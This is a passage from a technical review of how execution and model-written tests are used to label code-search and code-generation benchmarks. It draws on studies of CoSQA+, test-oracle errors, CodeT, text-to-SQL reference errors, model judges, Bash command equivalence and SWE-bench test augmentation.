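Claude went from first to last of the three models. With 300 pairs, each model's February score has a margin of error of about four points, so the change in order could easily be due to chance. The rises of more than six points for DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini are less likely to be. Easier pairs probably don't explain these rises, because they should have helped the experts too, and the experts' accuracy hardly changed. The experts' agreement was also nearly the same in February, at 0.85 with tests and 0.61 without. A change in the models' prompts or settings is one possible explanation.

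The later figures deserve more weight because the sample is more than three times as large. Execution removed four fifths of the best model's errors in the February version but just under half in the later one, so the comparison with single models seems to be sensitive to details of the set-up.

### Would newer models change the result?

All three single models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a replication with current ones. This matters because how much running tests helps depends on how many mistakes a model makes without them. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 95% balanced accuracy on Bayer and colleagues' C programs by reading alone. If a current model did as well on search queries, it would match the whole CoSQA+ pipeline without running anything. However, a model that reads code better may be no better at guessing what a six-word query means.

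A newer model would also improve the pipeline, since it would serve as screener and arbiter and write the tests. The pipeline's lead could shrink, or it could stay the same size while both methods become more accurate.

More recent comparisons of reading with execution don't settle how much accuracy execution adds. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), two model judges, one small and one stronger, graded programs written by damaged versions of a language model. One damaged version got at least one of 128 attempts right on 30.2% of problems according to strict execution, 85.7% according to the small judge and 95.2% according to the stronger judge. The judges also accepted some programs that weren't valid code, which running them would have revealed.

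The gap is so large partly because the measure magnifies false acceptances: a single one in 128 attempts counts against the judge. If every wrong program had the same independent chance of acceptance, a false acceptance rate of about 1.2% would produce the small judge's score. The true rate was probably higher, since wrong programs must be harder to detect on some problems than on others. The larger judge did worse than the smaller one here, so size alone didn't solve the problem. Both judges belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which also dates from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about current models.

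A judge can also be trained to decide when to run code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TIR-Judge, a model trained through trial and reward to write and run code while it reasons about a verdict. The training mixes tasks where execution can check the answer, such as contest programming, with tasks where it usually can't, such as dialogue, so that the model learns when running code is worthwhile. Similar training might improve the screener's choice of which pairs to test, although nobody appears to have tried TIR-Judge on CoSQA+.

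A direct replication would be easy. The 1,000 human-verified pairs in the public release are presumably the ones used in the evaluation, and labelling all of them would cost about 62 cents at the original price per pair. Current models might cost many times that and still be affordable. However, the labels have been public since 2025, so a newer model may have been trained on some of them. A fair test would need a new sample from the other 411,000 pairs, and experts to spend half an hour on each pair in the sample.

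## When can tests written by a model be trusted?

Tests written by a model are most trustworthy when someone can first run them against a solution known to be correct. Without that check, the kind of error depends largely on what the model saw when it wrote the tests. If it saw the code, the tests may confirm whatever the code does, including its bugs, and if it saw only the task description, they often reject code that works.

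### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a test's expected result right. As the review *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) points out, that result has to reflect what the program should do, which may differ from what it does.

A model might test a function for the query "python days between two dates" with 28 February and 1 March 2024. The difference is 2 days because 2024 was a leap year. The model will write 1 as the expected result if it leaves out the leap day, or 3 if it interprets the query as including both dates. Either test fails a function that correctly returns 2. Running the test doesn't reveal the mistake, because the computer only checks whether the function's result equals the expected one.

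These tests are too strict and lead to false rejections. A test can also be too weak and lead to false acceptances. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, illustrate both errors with a function that should return the largest number in a list. A complete check of its result is:

```python
def check(result, numbers):
    return result in numbers and all(result >= n for n in numbers)
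```

Without the condition `result in numbers`, the check would accept 20 as the largest number in `[5, 2, 10]`. An extra condition that the result can't be negative would make it reject −2, which is the largest number in `[-5, -2, -10]`.

This kind of check is called a post-condition. It works for any input, so nobody has to calculate the answer to each test case, but the model still has to write the rule correctly. Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 models to write complete post-conditions for 40 programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. No model got every task right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

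### Tests written with the code in view

The survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that 75% of the methods that use a model to generate expected results put the program under test in the prompt, while 30% include a specification. The CoSQA+ generator is given the code too.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models' tests detect faults when the models write them from the task description, the faulty code or both. They first had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to problems from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. From the faulty solutions that failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests, they chose the one with the least obvious fault for each problem. The models then wrote tests for these programs. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the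 faulty program and passed on the reference solution, which is known to be correct.

Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults. Adding the faulty code to the prompt lowered detection by 13 percentage points on average. Then removing the description lowered it by only 2 more points, so the models seem to have relied mostly on the code once they could see it. When the faulty program was the model's own answer earlier in the same conversation, detection was about 14%.

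Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues had the models summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their tests afterwards. With each method, the tests' fault detection rate was 13 to 16 points lower than that of tests written from the description alone. Deliberately vague versions of the MBPP descriptions also produced better tests than the original descriptions combined with the code. This is encouraging for code search, although a six-word query is probably even vaguer.

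The main weakness of tests written by models that saw the code was probably their expected results. In many cases, these tests triggered the faulty behaviour more often than tests written from the description, yet they detected fewer faults. The models chose useful inputs but accepted the wrong outputs as correct.

Seeing code can help a model write tests if the code is correct. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that models chose better test inputs for programming-contest problems when they could read a correct human solution, especially on hard problems. But an annotator doesn't know whether the code is correct, which is why the pair needs a label.

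A second experiment, on larger programs, shows how often tests confirm a fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, 2026) took 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and inserted small faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code after seeing the faulty version but not the correct one. The researchers ran every test on both versions, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes and what would happen if an annotator labelled both versions by the test result alone.

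| Faulty code | Correct code | Effect on the labels | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Both right | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Both wrong | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | False acceptance of the faulty code | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | False rejection of the correct code | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In each library, tests that enforced the fault were at least 3.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model's test required that error, so it passed on the faulty code and would fail once somebody fixed the bug.

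This outcome was more likely because the model could revise each test up to six times to make it pass on the faulty code, as existing tools for this kind of testing do. CoSQA+ repairs only missing modules, so its repairs are less likely to make a test agree with wrong code. The faults were also small changes to large libraries, and these are harder to notice than a search result that does a different job. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in CoSQA+, but they show that a test can run without errors and still support the wrong label.

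### Tests written from the description alone

Hiding the code from a model prevents it from copying the code's behaviour into its tests. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results from a written requirement without seeing the program. Their answers agreed more with the requirement than with the program, although the study covered only ten bugs.

The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues used only faulty programs, so it couldn't show how often these tests would reject a correct one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They collected 2,464 solutions written by two Qwen2.5 models for the 164 Python problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. Of these solutions, 1,560 were correct and 904 were wrong, according to the benchmark's full test suite.

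Each model in the experiment did two jobs. As a judge, it read a problem description and one solution and answered yes or no. As a test author, it read only the description and wrote a suite of tests, which the researchers ran on the solutions to that problem. A solution had to pass every check in the suite. The models answered in one attempt, without reasoning first.

| Model | F1 as a judge | Correct solutions its suites accepted | Wrong solutions its suites rejected | Suites that accepted the reference solution |
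|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.763 | 33.1% | 93.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.853 | 18.6% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.742 | 28.9% | 97.1% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.895 | 42.2% | 96.6% | 39.0% |

The suites caught nearly all the wrong solutions, but mostly because they rejected most correct solutions too. Even the largest model's suites rejected 58% of the correct solutions. Results were similar on 378 problems from MBPP+, where suites by the same four models rejected between 56% and 79% of correct solutions.

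Chen and colleagues conclude that models are much better at judging solutions than at writing tests for them. Their comparison uses F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of correct solutions that are accepted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 makes some of the judges look better than they are. Since 63% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.78, slightly more than the 3B and 14B models scored, so their F1 scores don't show that judging worked better than testing. Judging did work better for the 7B and 72B models. Whatever their mix of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions, the 7B model's F1 of 0.853 as a judge implies a balanced accuracy of at least 70%, and the 72B model's 0.895 implies at least 80%. Their test suites had balanced accuracies of 58% and 69%.

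A 2024 study by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis found the opposite, that models were better at writing expected results than at recognising correct ones. Chen and colleagues point out that the tasks differed. In the 2024 study, a model wrote a single expected result and judged test code, while in theirs it wrote a whole test suite and judged solutions.

A longer suite is more likely to reject correct solutions, because one wrong check is enough to reject all of them. If a model gets each expected result right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a suite of ten checks will be entirely right only about 35% of the time.

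### What was wrong with the suites

To find out why the suites rejected correct code, Chen and colleagues audited another set of 164 suites, which the 14B model had written under a stricter prompt. They ran each suite on the benchmark's reference solution:

- 34 suites (21%) accepted it.
- 115 suites (70%) ran properly but rejected it because a check failed.
- 15 suites (9%) crashed.

Most of the bad suites were therefore valid programs. Many contained a wrong expected value, like the test that expects 1 day between 28 February and 1 March. Others added a requirement that wasn't in the problem description. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for a function that separates groups of balanced parentheses, and its description doesn't mention malformed input. The 14B model's suite required the function to raise an error on malformed input. The reference solution doesn't raise one, so it failed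 the suite.

The models in Jin and Chen's experiment also invented requirements when they read correct code. If a model writes such a requirement into a test, correct code can fail it, and the failed run makes the wrong label look more objective.

The 14B model's test suites accepted between 29% and 51% of correct solutions, depending on which of four prompts was used. Even with the prompt that gave the highest share, they rejected 49% of correct solutions.

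Chen and colleagues also tested two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Without reasoning, their suites accepted 36% and 44% of correct solutions, about the same as the suites by Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers then turned reasoning on at a low setting for 80 of the problems:

| Model | Reasoning | F1 as a judge | Correct solutions its suites accepted | F1 of its suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
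| GPT-5.1 | Off | 0.867 | 38.7% | 0.558 |
| GPT-5.1 | On | 0.918 | 31.6% | 0.477 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 0.924 | 49.0% | 0.650 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 0.960 | 78.7% | 0.864 |

Reasoning greatly improved Claude's tests, although its suites still rejected about a fifth of the correct solutions. Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1, whose small decline could be chance. These results suggest that a strong model can write more accurate tests when it reasons through the expected values, but that reasoning doesn't always help. Since the reasoning setting was low and newer models exist, the Qwen2.5 suites' acceptance rates of 19% to 42% shouldn't be taken as typical of current models.

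### How much a pass or a failure proves

The reliability of a test result depends on the mix of candidates as well as on the test. As before, let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate is correct if it passes and wrong if it fails:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)a}$$

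$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fail}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{(1-p)(1-a)+pr}$$

The suites by Qwen2.5-72B accepted 42.2% of correct solutions and rejected 96.6% of wrong ones, so $r = 0.578$ and $a = 0.034$. For 1,000 candidates, these rates give:

| Share correct | Correct, pass | Wrong, pass | Correct, fail | Wrong, fail | A pass is right | A failure is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 211 | 17 | 289 | 483 | 93% | 63% |
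| One fifth | 84 | 27 | 116 | 773 | 76% | 87% |

When half of the candidates are correct, a pass is strong evidence that a candidate is correct, and a failure is weak evidence that it is wrong. When only a fifth are correct, failures identify wrong candidates more reliably than passes identify correct ones, but mostly because wrong candidates are so common. A failure raises the chance that a candidate is wrong only from 80% to 87%, while a pass raises the chance that it is correct from 20% to 76%.

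Passing one of these suites multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $0.422/0.034$, or about 12, whatever share of the candidates is correct. Failing one multiplies the odds that it is wrong by only $0.966/0.578$, or about 1.7. In the pool that Chen and colleagues used, where 63% of candidates were correct, a candidate that failed was still slightly more likely to be correct than wrong.

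Better tests mainly make a failure stronger evidence that a solution is wrong. Assuming the 80-problem sample had the same share of correct solutions as the full pool, the test suites Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with reasoning rejected about 94% of the wrong solutions. If half of the candidates were correct, about 93% of those that passed would still be correct, but about 82% of those that failed would be wrong, instead of 63%.

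The row for one fifth is the closer match for CoSQA+, but the tests in CoSQA+ may have a different balance of errors. The generator can copy the candidate's behaviour into its tests, which makes a pass less informative than these figures indicate. This gives some support to the arbiter's instructions, which let it overrule a passing test more easily than a failing one. If the generator worked from the query alone, the opposite rule would make more sense.

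### Checking the tests against a reference solution

The test suites that Chen and colleagues collected were either quite good or almost useless. The 39% of Qwen2.5-72B's suites that accepted the reference solution rejected only 1.4% of the other correct solutions. The rest must have rejected roughly 94% of them. This suggests filtering suites by running each one on a solution known to be correct and discarding those that reject it.

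Qwen2.5-72B's filtered suites rejected 91.9% of wrong solutions, compared with 96.6% for all its suites. If half of the candidate solutions were correct, a solution that failed the filtered suites would be wrong 98% of the time, up from 63% without the filter, and one that passed would be correct 92% of the time, about the same as before. So the filter removes most false rejections but doesn't make a pass more reliable. It also discards 61% of the 72B model's suites and 80% of the 7B model's.

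Many of the discarded suites can be repaired. If a test expects 1 day between 28 February and 1 March 2024 and the reference solution returns 2, a program can replace the 1 with a 2. Chen and colleagues did this for the 14B model's audited suites without deleting any checks, which raised the number that accepted the reference solution from 34 to 113 out of 164. The accepted suites rejected 3.6% of other correct solutions and still caught 94.6% of wrong ones, so the model had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the expected outputs.

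Repair helped even more when a weaker model wrote the tests. The filter alone kept only 4% of the suites Mistral-7B wrote in this experiment, and 43% of those were so weak that they accepted every solution. Repair made more than ten times as many suites usable, and none of them accepted every solution.

*Coding Triangle* also supports having models write the test inputs and a trusted solution supply the expected outputs. Zhang and colleagues had models write solutions and tests for 200 contest problems. When a model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, its own solutions passed up to 40% more often than they did on the official tests. When the official solution supplied the outputs, they passed at most 5% more often. A model that misunderstands a problem can make the same mistake in its solution and its test, so the wrong solution passes.

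Asking the model to review its own tests is a weaker safeguard for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognised up to 90% of official test cases as correct, but when models reviewed their own test cases, most of their mistakes were approving bad ones.

Repair has limits even when a reference solution is available. Every audited suite that still failed after repair required the code to raise an error that the task description never mentioned, and changing an expected value can't remove that requirement. The reference may also be wrong or make an arbitrary choice. For example, if the reference counts both end dates, the repaired test will reject a function that counts only one, even though the query allows either.

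The low false rejection rates also depended partly on the solutions in the pool. Qwen2.5 models wrote all of them, so they probably resembled the code that a Qwen2.5 model writing the tests would have produced. Chen and colleagues tried a second pool of 1,781 correct solutions by models from other families. The false rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4% for the 14B model's filtered suites, from 3.6% to 7.5% for its repaired suites, and from 5.9% to 16.1% for the repaired Mistral-7B suites. All of these solutions passed the benchmark's full test suite, so the rejections came from details the tests shouldn't have checked.

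Code search rarely has a reference solution, because the purpose of the labelling is to find correct code. A person could verify one function for each CoSQA+ query, but this would be a lot of work for more than 20,000 queries, and some queries have no correct candidate. Checking a single input and output for each query would take less work but catch fewer bad tests. The candidates for a query also take different inputs and return results in different forms, so tests written for one may not run on another.

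### Adding tests and comparing solutions

Researchers were working on weak tests before models wrote most tests. HumanEval originally had fewer than ten tests per problem on average, and some wrong solutions passed them all. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced EvalPlus in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. EvalPlus prompts a model for some interesting inputs, changes them automatically to produce many more, and runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval.

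Prasetya and colleagues tested their post-conditions in a similar way. They made faulty versions of each program and used their outputs as examples that a good post-condition should reject. These extra cases exposed wrong post-conditions that had passed the hand-written tests.

Adding tests reduces false acceptances, which would also help some repository benchmarks with weak tests, but it doesn't reduce false rejections. If a model calculates the expected outputs itself, each new test could have a wrong answer and reject working code. EvalPlus avoids this by taking the expected outputs from the reference solution, so it has the same limits as repair. EvalPlus also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

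CodeT, a method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2023, works without a reference. A model writes many solutions and, separately, many tests, and a computer runs every solution on every test. CodeT then groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. The score of a group is

$$\text{score} = \text{number of solutions} \times \text{number of tests they pass}$$

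and CodeT picks a solution from the group with the highest score. For example, 8 solutions that pass the same 12 tests score 96, while 20 solutions that pass the same 3 tests score 60. A single bad test does little damage, because a correct solution doesn't have to pass every test. The method assumes that correct solutions agree with each other and that wrong ones fail in different ways.

That assumption often fails for solutions written by models. Zhang and colleagues compared which tests each faulty solution passed and failed. Most pairs of model-written solutions had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means an identical pattern. Human mistakes varied more. Combining tests from several models caught more errors than using one model's tests, so an annotator that uses CodeT's approach should probably use tests from more than one model.

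Human-written search candidates would make more varied mistakes, but an embedding search returns functions that merely resemble the query, whereas CodeT starts with attempts at the same task. For "python remove duplicates from list and keep order", most of the 20 candidates might remove duplicates without keeping the order. Those functions would produce matching outputs and pass any test where the output happens to be in the right order, so the largest group could consist entirely of wrong answers. An annotator also has to label all 20 candidates, while CodeT only has to find one good solution.

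## How do other benchmarks use execution to set labels?

Unlike CoSQA+, most benchmarks that label answers by running them take the expected result from a source that exists before anyone looks at the candidate. The source can be the tests from a programming contest, a query or command that a person wrote as the right answer, the fix that a project's developers adopted, or a program that inspects the computer after the candidate runs. Each source prevents some of the labelling errors in CoSQA+ but introduces others.

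### Contest tests

CoREB, the code search benchmark by Xue and colleagues, starts from 342 problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems with tests. All solutions to a contest problem must meet the same specification, unlike the candidates in CoSQA+, so one set of tests can label all of them.

Because models may have memorised the original problems, Xue and colleagues had an OpenAI model rewrite each problem and its tests with new names, stories and examples but the same underlying task. People checked the rewrites, and the researchers confirmed that solutions that passed the old tests also passed the new ones. The second check guards against new tests that reject good code, but not against new tests that are too easy.

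Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 3,414 solutions in five programming languages, of which 1,065 (31%) passed every test. CoREB also keeps the 2,349 that failed. For a given query, a correct solution gets a 2, a failed solution to the same problem gets a 1, and everything else has no grade. A search system gets credit only for solutions graded 2, and a failed solution near the top of the ranking lowers its score by taking a correct solution's place.

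The failed solutions serve the same purpose as the near-clones in ExecRetrieval, but come from real attempts at the problem. Embedding models have trouble with them too. Xue and colleagues looked at queries where the top ten results included both a correct and a failed solution. For each of the eleven models, a failed solution ranked above the best correct one in more than 55% of these queries. The rate for Gemini Embedding 2 was 64%, with an average of 2.1 failed solutions in the top ten. If two failed solutions and one correct one were ordered randomly, a failed one would come first 67% of the time, so the model may be doing little better than chance.

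Solutions without a grade count as wrong. This is safe when the query is a full problem statement, because a solution to one contest problem rarely solves another. It's less safe for CoREB's short keyword queries, which average 19 tokens (word fragments). No model scored above 0.015 on these queries, on a ranking measure from 0 to 1, whereas every model scored at least 0.45 on abbreviated problem descriptions. Xue and colleagues conclude that searching with short queries is an unsolved problem.

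The scores look too low for that to be the whole explanation. If three of the 1,744 solutions in the collection were correct for a query, a random ranking would score about 0.004, but Gemini Embedding 2 scored 0.000. Perhaps the short queries fit several problems, but only the solutions to one of them are labeled as correct. The solutions to the others would then be missing positives.

### A specific error message

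*Delulu* needs no expected output. Each of its 1,951 items is a gap in a real source file from GitHub, with two ways to fill it. One is the original code, and the other is a version Claude Sonnet wrote that differs only in one invented element, such as a method, argument, variable or module. For example, `df.remove_nulls()` looks like a normal call to the data library pandas, but pandas has no such method.

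At first, the altered version was assumed to be wrong only because Claude had been told to make it wrong. The benchmark later replaced this assumption with a check that runs both versions in a container. The original has to run without an error, and the altered version has to fail with the type of error that matches the invented element. Accepting any crash would be a much weaker requirement, because a missing library can also cause one, as in CoSQA+.

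The method works on only a small part of real code, because about 5% of the collected files could run without the rest of their repository. Of the pairs from those files, about 40% passed the check at the first attempt and 75% after Claude repaired the container. The benchmark also leaves out mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as a wrong formula, because labelling them would require project tests, model judges or human raters.

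Three experts reviewed the 1,957 pairs that had passed the check. They accepted 1,744, edited the altered code in 207 to fit its context better, and rejected 6 (0.3%). The edited pairs then had to pass the check again. The low rejection rate is reassuring, but the experts could see which version was supposed to be correct, so they didn't confirm the labels independently.

The researchers used these labels to test eight models that judged the code by reading it. Claude 4.5 Opus did best, accepting 98.2% of the originals, rejecting 93.8% of the altered versions, and getting both right in 92.1% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini got both right in 52.3%. Invented modules were the hardest for Claude, at 83.4%, probably because the code doesn't show whether a module exists. The results understate how well models would do on typical code, since the researchers kept only pairs that misled an earlier panel of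 judges. That panel included GPT-5.2-Codex, which came second with 88.2% and may have scored lower for that reason.

### A reference query for a database

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In the benchmarks Spider and BIRD, each question comes with a reference query, written by a person as the right answer. A computer runs the system's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. The share of queries with matching results is the system's execution accuracy.

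A wrong query can produce the right table by chance. Suppose the question is "Which books published after 2000 cost less than 10 dollars?" and the database contains two books:

| title | year | price |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 2005 | 8 |
| Birds | 2012 | 15 |

```sql
-- reference query
SELECT title FROM books WHERE year > 2000 AND price < 10;

-- system's query
SELECT title FROM books WHERE price < 10;
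```

Both queries return "Atlas" on this table, even though the system's query ignores the year of publication. In a second database with a 1990 book that costs 6 dollars, only the system's query would return that book.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, therefore compare queries on a set of databases $S$. A query $q$ counts as correct if it gives the same result as the reference query $g$ on all of them:

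$$q(D) = g(D) \quad \text{for every } D \in S$$

To choose the databases, they made an average of 94 variants of each reference query in Spider, each with one small change, such as `>` instead of `>=` or a missing condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout. These included values from the queries and values just above or below them. They added a database to $S$ only if it distinguished the reference query from a variant that the databases already in $S$ had not.

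A single database failed to separate 5% of the variants from their references, while 1,000 databases left less than 1%. Some of the remaining variants weren't mistakes. For example, the number of rows in a group is always at least 1, so "more than 1" and "not equal to 1" mean the same thing.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces random databases with a targeted search. It translates the two queries into logical formulas and looks for a database of limited size on which their results differ. With this method, the measured accuracy of ten systems on BIRD fell by between 11.3% and 14.2%.

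Klopfenstein and colleagues found that when a rejected query and the reference query returned different results, the mistake was often in the reference. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query should exclude two codes for normal results, `-` and `+-`, but its condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats `'+-'` as false, so the condition excludes only the first code. On BIRD's own database, a query that correctly excluded both codes returned the same date of birth as the reference, which hid the mistake. The search then found a database on which the two queries returned different results, so the correct query went from accepted to rejected.

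Testing on more databases reduces false acceptances only when the reference is right. If the reference is wrong, the extra databases can turn a correct label into a false rejection.

### How often the reference is wrong

The reference is often wrong in BIRD and in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a subset of BIRD and 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow. Jin and Zhu had an agent based on OpenAI's o3 run queries to look for mistakes in each example. Two researchers checked every example it flagged and confirmed 83% of its reports on BIRD. They then looked for similar mistakes in other examples and added mistakes found in an earlier audit.

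The most common problem was a misunderstanding of the data, which affected 58% of the faulty examples in both benchmarks. In BIRD's student club database, an event can have several rows in the budget table, and some reference queries don't add them up. Other reference queries rely on false assumptions, such as that "K-12" (kindergarten to grade 12) means grades 1 to 12.

An example counted as faulty in these rates can still have a correct label. About 30% of the faulty BIRD examples have an ambiguous question, which Jin and Zhu count as an error even if the reference query is one reasonable reading of it. A wrong reference query can also return the right table. Their corrections to a random sample of 100 BIRD examples are a better guide to how many labels are wrong. They changed 48 examples and rewrote the reference query in 41.

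Jin and Zhu also added rows to the database for six examples, so that wrong queries would no longer match by chance. One question asks which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and in alphabetical order an 11-minute lap comes before a 2-minute one. A query that sorts the text can therefore miss the slowest driver, but BIRD's data didn't expose this. They added a driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes.

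Audits of the same material can give quite different error rates. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) reports possible mistakes in 25.5% of the reference queries for BIRD's financial database. An earlier audit cited by Jin and Zhu found errors in 49% of the financial examples. Part of the gap may come from what each audit counted, since an example can have a faulty question but a correct query.

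### A model judge for the result tables

*FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) measured how often comparing result tables gives the wrong label. It used 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD, 100 that produced the same result as the reference and 100 that did not. Three SQL experts decided which queries were correct. They judged 21 of the matching queries wrong and 17 of the non-matching queries right, so comparing results gave the same label as the experts for 81% of the queries.

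A correct query can return a different table from the reference query for harmless reasons. It might put the last name before the first name, or return both students tied for the highest score when the reference returns only one.

Kim and colleagues added a model judge whose task depends on whether the query results match. If they match, the judge looks for signs that the match was lucky, such as a missing condition. It doesn't see the results in this case, because models that were shown matching results sometimes accepted wrong queries. If the results differ, the judge sees both tables and decides whether the difference matters and whether the reference is wrong.

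With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.62 to 0.87. The experts accepted about half of the queries, so a kappa of 0.87 corresponds to about 93.5% accuracy. Another method, in which GPT-4o only compared the text of the two queries, was 76.5% accurate, which is lower than execution alone.

A more recent method, *ROSE*, depends less on the reference. One model judges the query using only the question, and a second then uses the reference query to challenge that judgment. On a validation set made for ROSE, its agreement with experts, measured by kappa, was nearly 24% higher than the next-best method's.

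Some tasks are hard to label without a judge. *FlinkEval* covers queries on streams of data, where the results keep changing as new data arrives, so simply comparing two tables doesn't work. Two models each read the question, both queries and both outputs, and a third model decides if the first two disagree.

The judge can also introduce errors if nobody checks its decisions. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), 73.5% of 3,840 answers matched the reference exactly. A model judge then reviewed the answers that ran but didn't match and accepted 459 of them, which raised the score to 85.5%. Because the judge reviewed only answers that didn't match, it could correct false rejections but not false acceptances, so the score could only go up. The study reports no manual check of the 459 and notes that the 12-point increase depends on unvalidated decisions.

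Such checks can reveal serious problems. Liu and colleagues tested a GPT-4o-mini judge already in use in a commercial product. On a random sample, its kappa with human labels was only 0.42. On another set, which they chose to contain many disagreements, it rejected 77.1% of the queries that people considered faithful to the question. A newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached a kappa of 0.72. Pairing the old judge with a stronger one lowered agreement. Three strong judges reached a kappa of 0.79 on the 89.7% of cases where their verdicts were unanimous.

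### A reference command for the shell

Commands for the Linux shell Bash have the same problem, because different commands can do the same job. The report *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021) gives the example of listing all the files in a folder and its subfolders, which `tree`, `ls -R` and `find` can all do. It suggests running the commands in a controlled environment to compare them, but warns that side effects, such as changes to files, are hard to compare.

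Two correct commands can print different output. For a request to print the disk usage of the current folder, `du -s .` gives a plain number and `du -d 0 -h` gives a rounded size with a unit. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, therefore ran both commands and had a model compare the outputs, taking the request into account.

The test used 300 pairs of equivalent commands and 300 pairs of non-equivalent ones. The table gives the accuracy of five ways of comparing the pairs, with and without the commands' output. The first two calculate a similarity score from shared words or embeddings, and the other three prompt a language model.

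| Comparison by | Commands only | With the output of both commands |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 73% | 82% |
| Embeddings | 85% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 95% |

Running the commands helped every method, and the best was GPT-4 given the output. GPT-4 improved almost entirely by recognising more of the equivalent pairs, 91% with the output compared with 51% without it. It accepted hardly any non-equivalent pairs in either case.

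Those other pairs were easy, however, because Westenfelder and colleagues made them by shifting a column of the dataset by ten places, which paired each command with one for an unrelated task. The experiment is good evidence that execution reduces false rejections, but it provides very little evidence about near-clones, such as a command that finds files from the last hour and one that finds files older than an hour. The 95% would probably be lower on such pairs.

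Running commands can also cause labelling errors. Westenfelder and colleagues found errors in 102 of the 224 instruction-command pairs in InterCode, an earlier Bash benchmark. In 32 of these pairs, the problem was in the container, such as a missing file that a correct command needed. They also fixed a bug in the script that resets the containers. The bug had let the two environments become different, so the same command could have produced different results in each.

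In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025) study scripts that repair faults in computer systems. They note that tests of such scripts are complex to build and only work offline. They therefore ran the scripts in a test environment only to evaluate models that judge the code by reading it. The best judges were up to 8% better than an earlier method.

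### The developers' own fix

SWE-bench uses problem reports from 12 Python projects on GitHub. A coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) reads a report and writes a patch (a set of changes to the project's code). The patch must pass the tests that came with the developers' own fix, without breaking tests that passed before.

The developers wrote these tests for their own fix, so the tests may not catch every incorrect one. In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a function that fits curves must handle missing data. In the original test, the x and y values are missing from the same rows. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, which works in that case. But if only an x value is missing, the two lists have different lengths and the patch raises an error.

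Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks), at an average cost of $1.60 per task. They ran the new tests on the developers' fix, which served as the reference solution, and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch and the fix behaved differently, two researchers examined the case and made the final decision.

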